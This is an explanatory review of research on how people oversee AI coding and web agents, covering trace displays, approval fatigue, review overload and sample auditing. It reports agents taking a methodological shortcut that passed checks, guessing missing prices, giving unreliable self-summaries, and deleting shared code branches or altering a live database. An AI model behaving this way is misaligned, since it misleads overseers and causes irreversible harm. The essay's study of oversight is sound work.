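Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to check the code in the second round, making an extra check in 33 of 36 attempts in the first round and 32 of 35 in the second. But they recognised the defect in eight more attempts, five because more participants produced useful evidence and three because fewer misread it.

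The improvement in recognising and resolving defects was significant after allowing for the different tasks. The increases in task-related checks and useful evidence were not significant, so it's less certain that people became better at choosing what to test.

Feedback between the rounds may have caused the improvement. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, said that learning they had failed one "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". But everyone also had more practice with the agent, the interface and this kind of task by then. Every participant got feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Researchers could separate the two by giving half the participants their results between rounds and the other half only at the end.

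Even if feedback alone produced the effect, programmers at work rarely learn as soon as these participants did whether code that passed every check was correct. An employer could imitate this feedback by planting errors, but programmers would probably find real silent defects much less often than the participants did, and so have less reason to keep looking.

Participants' average confidence on silent-defect tasks also remained almost unchanged after feedback, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. They became better at finding defects, but not much better at knowing when they had missed one.

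### Showing what the checks leave out

The experiment suggests two remedies that Dissanayake and colleagues did not test. One is for the software to show which requirements the passing checks do not cover. For the billing function, it could list approved charges and cancellations as tested and refunds as untested. This would help the programmer decide where to start, the step at which most attempts went wrong.

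By a rough calculation, such a display could have raised the share of participants who fixed the defect from 39% to about 75%. In the experiment, 26 of the 35 participants who produced useful evidence fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant made no extra check, checked only in general terms, or examined the wrong risk. If the display had led all of those 34 to produce useful evidence, and they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 35, about 25 more would have fixed the defect. A real display would do less well, because some people would ignore it and some untested cases would not appear on it.

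The software could mark "merge overlapping classes" as tested after a check with two overlapping classes, even though nobody had tried back-to-back classes, where one starts exactly when the other ends. The mark might even discourage the programmer from trying that case. A useful display would have to list the important cases within each requirement, which is much harder to do automatically.

*FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on projects that grew in stages. Even when an agent's own checks addressed every stated criterion, 45% of the stages failed hidden tests. Most of these failures followed an earlier error that the agent had not noticed. If the agent that wrote the code also decides which requirements count as tested, its labels could give false reassurance about requirements it misunderstood.

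It might be safer to show the programmer concrete examples to judge. "Charge 40, refund 40, balance 40" looks wrong to almost anyone, but an assertion about refunds takes some effort to read. An earlier user study, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), found that people reported less mental effort when an AI assistant used test cases to help them evaluate its code. The researchers suggested that the tests gave people something concrete to reason about.

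### Teaching people to write a test that could fail

The other remedy is to teach programmers to look for a case that would expose a mistake. They would imagine a plausible way for the agent to get a requirement wrong, such as treating refunds as cancellations. Then they would find an input for which the right and wrong versions give different answers, and write down the correct answer before running the code.

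In five attempts, people produced the right evidence but misread it. Writing down the expected answer first could help, because someone who has written "0" is less likely to overlook a balance of 40.

Many programmers already know how to find counterexamples, but they don't always look for them in time. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged assertions. The participants used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they used it to confirm a suspicion they already had. Programmers may never suspect a silent defect, so training should make looking for counterexamples a routine step, even when the code looks fine.

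Programmers can apply the same idea to tests that an AI has written. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator in charge of a project recreated particular failures to see whether the tests would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator said. A programmer could take a correct version of the billing function, remove the line that subtracts refunds, and run the tests again. If the tests still passed, the programmer would know that they didn't check whether refunds were subtracted.

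Nobody seems to have tested whether such training helps people catch silent defects. The closest evidence comes from education. Kazemitabaar (2025) compared ways of making learners think about AI-written code in two experiments, with 82 and then 42 people. The most effective way was to have learners say what should happen at each step before they saw the AI's code. This helped them apply what they had learned to similar tasks without AI, but the experiments didn't measure how well they caught an agent's mistakes.

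The training would also have to carry over to unfamiliar errors. People who experienced an aid's missed alarms during process-control training still followed its wrong diagnoses, and a programmer who has practised on refund defects might similarly overlook a defect involving two back-to-back classes. A fair test would train programmers on one set of defects and test them on a different set.

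## Reviewing a web agent's work: which displays help

Someone who has an AI agent look something up on the web can review only the answer and the agent's record of how it got there. They can't test the answer the way a programmer can run a function on a new example, and repeating the search by hand would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

A computer-use agent operates a browser by clicking, typing, scrolling and reading pages. Magentic-UI, an open-source program from Microsoft Research, gives people several ways to supervise such an agent. In an example from *Magentic-UI* (2025), an employee booking a shuttle edits the agent's plan to use the correct booking link, takes over the browser to choose a different seat, and approves the booking before it goes through. Approval can prevent an unwanted purchase, but it doesn't help a user who asked a question and got a plausible wrong answer.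 That user has to rely on the trace, which consists of the plans, actions, screenshots and summaries that the agent displays.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors with this trace and with other displays. Several of them had helped build Magentic-UI, so they had no obvious reason to bias the results against it. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

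### A question about aquarium tickets

One task in the first study was about a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old. The agent had to work out how much they would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times in a year.

The trace begins with the agent's plan. Under each step, it lists every action the agent took and why, and the user can collapse these lines into a short summary. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with the final answer and a summary of the process.

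The arithmetic is simple, but in six of 12 attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If its estimate was 5 dollars too low for one child, the saving over four visits would be wrong by 20 dollars and would look just as plausible. Only three participants noticed that the agent had guessed, and none of them found the right answer.

Ticket prices also varied by day. Three participants noticed, and they differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents could get a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

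Participants ran this task alongside two others:

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually did not scroll to the appetiser section |
| Compare aquarium passes with daily tickets | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed the youth price |

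These results cover the person and agent together, after the person had a chance to step in. They don't show what share of the agent's errors people caught, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't count the errors that participants fixed. They also chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and asked people to do all three tasks at once. However, they were generous in accepting the agent's default choices, such as non-resident prices, unless the participant had asked for something else.

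Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. A subtle error gives them no reason to open it. Others noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another noticed that the list had five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough, which is reasonable if the purpose is to choose a starter.

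### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text justified the answer, with underlined phrases that served as citations.
- A checklist showed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest tickets.

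Clicking on a part of any display opened the relevant screenshots with the evidence highlighted. The full trace remained available. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each display. The agent's answers to two of the three tasks were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
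| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist's large advantage over the flowchart is based on few judgements, since the percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, so the two errors shown with the checklist may have been easier to find, as some of the silent defects in code were. The result was a good reason to test the checklist properly, but it did not establish that the checklist was better.

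People liked the checklist best on average and the full trace least. But when some of them ranked the displays by how well they would help check an answer, the full trace came first because of its detail.

### Why a sensible plan persuades people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

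A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right if the agent nearly always has one. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of tasks, and it follows a sensible plan in 95% of the tasks it gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. A reviewer who sees a sensible plan should lower their estimate of the chance of error only from 10% to 9.5%. In the aquarium task, the plan to find the prices, multiply by four and subtract was sensible, but the agent made an error in finding the prices.

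This may be why people did worst with the flowchart. A box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or made it up. The full trace shows the difference, but only in one line among many, and people stop reading before they reach it. Any summary leaves out most lines, so whoever writes it must already know which one matters.

Reviewing the process can still expose some errors. One participant realised that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. The plan itself lacked this check, so an overview could reveal the error. Participants also felt lost when a display showed too little of the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

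Some participants trusted an answer just because it came with evidence. One accepted a wrong answer after seeing "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A display most needs to supply the criteria that a person fails to think of.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The third study tested a display that combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant line and screenshot.

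Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues balanced the tasks across the two displays, which removes the main weakness of the second study. Participants could search the web themselves and had about five minutes per task.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
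|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a slight correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. The times typically varied by about 62 seconds around their average, so the difference is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

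With so few people, these estimates are very rough. The interval for time includes both no effect and a very large one. The interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate decline to a large improvement. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and only just. That comparison is based on 11 missed errors with each display and treats them as independent, although some came from the same people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

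The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, which participants wrongly rejected twice with the ordinary trace and never with the new display. In this sample, they caught the same number of wrong answers with both, 13 of 24.

The new display may have made people's confidence less informative. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer reported an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so low confidence in an accepted answer was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Asking for a second check whenever the first reviewer felt unsure would have helped somewhat with the ordinary trace but apparently not with the new display. The programmers who missed silent defects were similarly confident in their work.

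The green ticks are a likely cause. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. They suspect that a column of ticks gave people false confidence. The ticks would be more trustworthy if they came from a separate check, such as one confirming that the price in the answer appeared on the page the agent cited. Researchers made the checklist by hand in this study, but in the real product software would have to produce it and would add its own mistakes.

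Participants could search the web, which may have hidden a benefit of the better display. Many did the task again themselves, which works equally well with either display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. When people are in a hurry, a better display might help more, but a misleading tick might also do more damage.

### What the agent did not do

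In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One described the difficulty: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

Omissions are the hardest errors to display because a trace records only what the agent did. Software can highlight a wrong price because the price appears in the trace, but a page the agent never opened leaves no line or screenshot. To flag that page, the software would need information that the page exists and matters, and an agent with that information would probably have opened it.

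A reviewer could check every tuna recipe on the agent's list, find each one correct, and approve the list even though it left out several others. The heading of the section that the agent skipped was visible in its browser, but to notice the omission, a reviewer had to wonder what was below it.

Listing assumptions helps with some omissions, since each assumption implies an alternative that the agent passed over. Users are unlikely to guess these choices from the answer. For example, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside Washington when it used the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box, but that they lived in Washington when it used the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which shows all its prices on one page. But the list can be incomplete too, and two participants became suspicious when it contained few assumptions or none.

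A display can also distinguish information that the agent couldn't find from information that contradicts the answer. One participant preferred the checklist for this reason and said that the other two displays conveyed confidence with little basis. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest showing dead ends as well. Software could also list the search results that the agent saw but didn't open, without having to determine whether they were important. The reviewer would then have to judge their importance, and a long list could again be too much to read.

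An agent that asks the user questions during the task prevents some omissions. Participants liked such questions and wanted more, preferably in a single batch. But an agent makes too many small choices to ask about each one, and many arise only after it has started.

### Making people think first

A better display helps only if people study it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, were surprised to find that participants in their online study often spent little time on an AI's explanation of its advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, had linked this kind of behaviour to effort and reward. In their five studies with 731 people, overreliance on AI depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were, and on how much money people could earn.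 They suggest that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because they don't make checking an answer easy enough.

Cognitive forcing aims to change how reviewers make decisions, rather than the explanations they see. The interface interrupts their usual mental shortcuts when they make a decision, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people.

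Participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was right about 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs worked as follows:

- Some people had to answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
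- Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- A third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The three forcing designs share a column because their results didn't differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
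| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI listed the ingredients it recognised in a photograph, and when it was wrong, the list left out the one that mattered. Nearly half of the people working without AI found that ingredient, but hardly anyone who saw the AI's list straight away did. Forcing closed less than half of this gap. If the people who had to answer before seeing the list did about as well as the average for forcing, many of them must have given the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one.

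Forcing didn't improve results across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately. That gap could be due to chance, but if both effects stayed the same with an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, forcing would add about two correct answers per 1,000 and lose about 50. These figures are a reason to run the experiment with rare errors rather than a forecast, since people might well override a better AI less often.

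Reviewers also wait longer per error as errors become rarer. With a 30-second wait on each item and one error in 100 items, a reviewer waits 50 minutes for each error that appears. If the wait raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, the reviewer would wait more than four hours for each additional error caught.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that helped them most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But designs with and without forcing didn't differ significantly in average ratings for willingness to use the system often (3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without) or for trust (3.72 and 3.91). The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 without forcing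 to 3.44 with it.

The paper also concludes that people who enjoy mental work benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, their rate of finding the right ingredient rose by 21 percentage points, barely more than the 17-point rise for everyone else. The conclusion is based mainly on a harder measure, whether people also chose the best replacement. On that measure, the rise was statistically significant only for those who enjoy mental work, which is weak evidence that the two groups differ.

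A gentler approach is to ask people for their reasoning and have the AI respond to it. In *AI help me think but for myself*, participants made investment decisions with an AI that built on their own rationale and with one that only made recommendations. The AI that built on their rationale led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better into their thinking, but the one that made recommendations took less mental effort to use and gave them more new ideas. Better investment decisions don't show that people would catch an AI's errors, and an AI that builds on a person's reasoning could also build on their mistakes.

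If users had to answer first, they would have no reason to use a web agent. They could instead note beforehand what a good answer needs, like the call-outs adapted from aviation. For the aquarium task, they would note the price of the passes, the ticket price for each family member, the days they would go, and whether they live in Washington. They would then compare these notes with the agent's requirements and assumptions, and anything that appeared only in the notes might be an omission. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend studying cognitive forcing in trace displays but did not include it in their own.

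### What reviewers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked potential reviewers what they would want from an interface in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They held four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants first checked an AI's grading of student tests, then discussed what they had needed and built paper models of a better interface.

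They had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure that borderline cases got a fair mark. Some preferred to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find subtle errors unless the AI happens to make them on those tests.

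From the discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four things that people wanted:

- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other reviewers and with the AI

They drew 12 recommendations for interface designers from these wishes and a theory of what makes work satisfying. The workshops recorded what people asked for but did not test whether an interface with these features would help anyone catch more errors, so the recommendations still need testing.

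The request for insight into the AI's decisions calls for some caution. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies had plenty of insight into the agent's process, and it often reassured them about wrong answers. The request for a clear role is easier to support. Someone with 15 seconds per answer can't check everything, find the worst mistakes and settle the close cases, so they need to know which of these is their job.

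Reviewers' preferences also matter because a display they dislike may work less well over time, which short experiments can't measure. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes, too little time to tire of the delays. Someone who faces the same 30-second wait hundreds of times a week may start answering messages until it ends.

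## AI agents at work: approving, auditing and steering

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are studying how they check the AI's work, and they usually have only that task to do. At work, people supervise AI agents in between other tasks and rarely find out which errors they missed. Researchers have begun to describe this supervision.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks acceptably. The team writes repeatable tasks, runs the agents on them, and examines the outputs, logs and failures. Passi and Singh took notes at meetings with the team and also interviewed people who build and use agents.

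They divide oversight into auditing an agent's work afterwards, watching it in real time, and steering the agent before it starts. Their examples, a few stories from one laboratory, show how each can work or go wrong, but not how often.

### The right number from one fly

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so it seemed to have passed.

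When the team checked the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at about the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Only an audit of the method could catch this shortcut, because the answer was close enough to the correct one. With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer, and most workplaces have no correct answer to compare it with.

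People can audit an agent's method only if they can read a record of it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. To answer this one trivia question, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. An agent can summarise its own reasoning, but Passi and Singh warn that such summaries are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

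### Watching and steering

Real-time monitoring could stop an error before it affects later steps, if the person knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

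Some errors don't show up in the plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the plot looks plausible, with the legs alternating. A short test recording in which a leg moves at a known frame would be a better check for this error.

Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but Ryo was explaining it in a conversation, and his team doesn't watch agents continuously as they work. The plot shows what a person could look for during a run, though it isn't evidence that people notice such things in time.

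Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits in advance. The laboratory team debated how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Telling the agent to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut with the single fly.

But steering only prevents errors that somebody foresees, and a person who spells out every step does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. The team also worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt and cost more to run with the maximal one.

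### What developers do

Software developers have more experience supervising agents than most people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers put in most of their effort before and after a run. Beforehand, some listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, or broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never went to look at its reasoning. Small tasks finished quickly, so there was little to watch. One developer found that when a run went wrong, correcting the agent didn't help and it was better to start again.

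Reviewing the finished code was harder. Developers understood it less well than code they had written themselves, and whenever the agent fixed something, they had to review it all again in case it had changed other parts. They relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
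- They skimmed summaries, explanations and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

The first two shortcuts resemble the ways people missed errors in the experiments with web agents and silent defects. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both could have misunderstood it in the same way.

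Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Shortcuts are reasonable for a prototype, and one developer was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another read every line of code that would go into a larger system. But the interviews can't show whether the shortcuts were worth the risk, because developers can't report errors they never noticed. People who give agents longer tasks may also have more reason to watch them.

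### What an approval rate can't show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that, over time, they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. A later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

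Both texts promote a mode in which software makes most of these decisions, so Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective. A high approval rate doesn't prove that it is, though Anthropic may well be right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which a careful user should refuse 20. The table compares a user who reads the requests with one who refuses 30 at random.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
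|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 97% | 97% |
| Bad requests refused, of 20 | 18 | about 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 980 | 12 | about 29 |

To tell these users apart, somebody has to know which requests were bad, either by planting bad ones or by auditing the requests that users approved. A rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become careless or the agent may have started making fewer bad requests.

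According to Blockchain News, Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% by the time they reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

This could be a sensible change from approving every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when necessary. But users who no longer receive approval requests can't refuse them, so interrupting becomes their main way to object. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if users were no more alert. Users may also interrupt because they changed their minds rather than because they caught an error.

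The rise in automatic approval may have causes other than growing trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have changed the settings to suit themselves as they learned the product. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also gives more ambitious tasks and a better product as reasons for the wider trend towards autonomy. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the agent, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

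### More code than people can review

Even attentive reviewers can run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had introduced a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

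The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If these shares cover the same periods as the rise in volume, then for every 100 pull requests before the rise, there were 310 after it. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

AI review filled part of the gap, rising from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that the company accepted barely changed, but that is weak evidence about silent defects.

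The people who did review AI-written code seem to have checked it before accepting it. After the mandate, they left about 9% more comments on it than on other code, and it took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. The bigger problem at this company may have been that so much code got no human review.

Data from other organisations suggest that the problem is concentrated among the most prolific contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among people who submitted unusually many pull requests, the share reviewed by someone else fell from about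 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Using AI to review code doesn't seem to eliminate developers' difficulty keeping up, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which looked for a link between the two. The study can't establish cause, since developers who were already overwhelmed may have been the most likely to turn to AI.

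### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so the person starts approving them out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice at the task and at judging evidence. The person is then less able to recognise a difficult case when one arises, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

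The paper adds that this could change the agents too. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later versions would then produce more of these summaries, making careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a working system.

The paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence on fading skills includes the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with AI. Neither involved people supervising an agent, and the Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant loss of skill. The paper also doesn't separate the effect of overseeing a system from the effect of no longer doing the work, which may erode skill on its own. A reviewer who regularly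 redoes samples of the work might keep the skill. Passi worked on this paper, the laboratory report and the developer interviews, so the agreement among the three isn't independent support.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as its plan unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt.

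They propose more than a dozen measures. The table lists the main ones and whether anyone has tested them.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Tested: cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice about meals but didn't end it |
| Reviewers state what an approval rests on, or what would change their mind | Studied in AI search and AI-assisted writing, but apparently not with people approving an agent's actions |
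| Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Tested in short flight simulations, where it helped; evidence from colonoscopy is unclear |
| Employers plant known errors in the agent's output | Tested in laboratories, where it mainly helped people find similar errors |
| Employers track review times and how often reviewers disagree with the agent | Not established as a measure of missed errors; time was a poor guide to silent defects |
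| Employers track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Employers track whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested |
| Reviewers take enforced breaks | Tested: breaks helped Mackworth's participants but not baggage screeners |
| Employers reward careful review and keep approval away from anyone who benefits from it | Bonuses for planted errors tested only on simulated reviewers |

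Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks reviewing time can leave a page open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game because they test whether the reviewer finds anything. Audits of approved work also test this, using errors the agent actually made.

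### Auditing a random sample

An organisation can have someone thoroughly check a random sample of outputs instead of having people glance at all of them. Suppose an agent writes 200 letters a day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every letter would take more than 33 hours of work a day, while checking 20 would take a little over three.

The number of outputs to audit depends on how rare a fault the organisation wants to find. If a share p of outputs contain the fault, the chance that one random output is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one instance, this must be no more than 0.05:

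n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault in 1 of 200 outputs, p is 0.005 and the audit must cover 598 outputs. If the auditor recognises only half of such faults, the chance of detecting one in each output falls to 0.0025, and the audit must cover about 1,197. At 20 letters a day, it then takes about 60 working days instead of 30.

The formula applies when the sample is a small part of a large body of work. If there were only 1,000 letters and five had the fault, checking 450 would be enough. Knowing where the fault can occur reduces the required sample more. If it can occur only in one identifiable tenth of the work, it affects 5% of the outputs there, and checking 59 of those would be enough.

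A larger sample doesn't help if the auditor can't recognise the fault. An auditor who had compared only the final speeds of the fruit flies would have approved the agent's shortcut however many runs they examined. An audit should therefore start from the original material and cover the method as well as the answer. Auditors who do the task themselves before looking at the agent's version avoid being led by it and get some of the unaided practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

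The audit sample has to be random. Looking only at outputs that drew complaints would miss the subtle errors, and letting reviewers choose which of their approvals to submit would make the results look better than they are. Sampling also lets an employer give one person enough time to check each output properly, which is difficult when that person has to approve every output as it arrives.

### When an audit comes too late

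Suppose an AI agent writes 200 letters a day and an auditor checks 20 of them. If 1 in 200 has a fault, about one faulty letter goes out every day. An auditor who recognises every fault takes ten working days on average to find the first, and one who recognises only half takes 20.

The delay in random sampling is acceptable if the harm is small, builds up slowly and can be undone. Suppose each faulty letter overcharges a customer by 15 euros. After 60 working days, the total is only about 900 euros. Because an AI system may repeat a mistake whenever the same circumstances arise, one faulty letter can help the company find many others and refund everyone affected.

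Auditing after the fact doesn't suit actions that do serious harm at once. Anthropic's list of past incidents includes an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another that tried to alter a live database. A later audit might explain what went wrong, but it couldn't prevent the damage. Anthropic's automatic mode screens riskier actions before they happen, but it lets the agent change files inside a project without a separate check, because the developer can review those changes later in the version history.

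Organisations could divide people's attention in the same way, requiring approval for the few actions they can't undo and auditing a sample of the rest. Reviewers would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of those would probably be bad, so reviewers should be less likely to miss a bad one.

But slow harm isn't always reversible. A missed cancer may take a year to cause symptoms, and a wrongly rejected applicant may have taken another job by the time anyone reviews the decision. The audit then has to happen while there is still time to act. An employer can audit a sample of rejections before sending them out, and a laboratory can check an agent's method before publishing the result. If the biologists had found the single-fly shortcut at that stage of a real study, they could have rerun the analysis.
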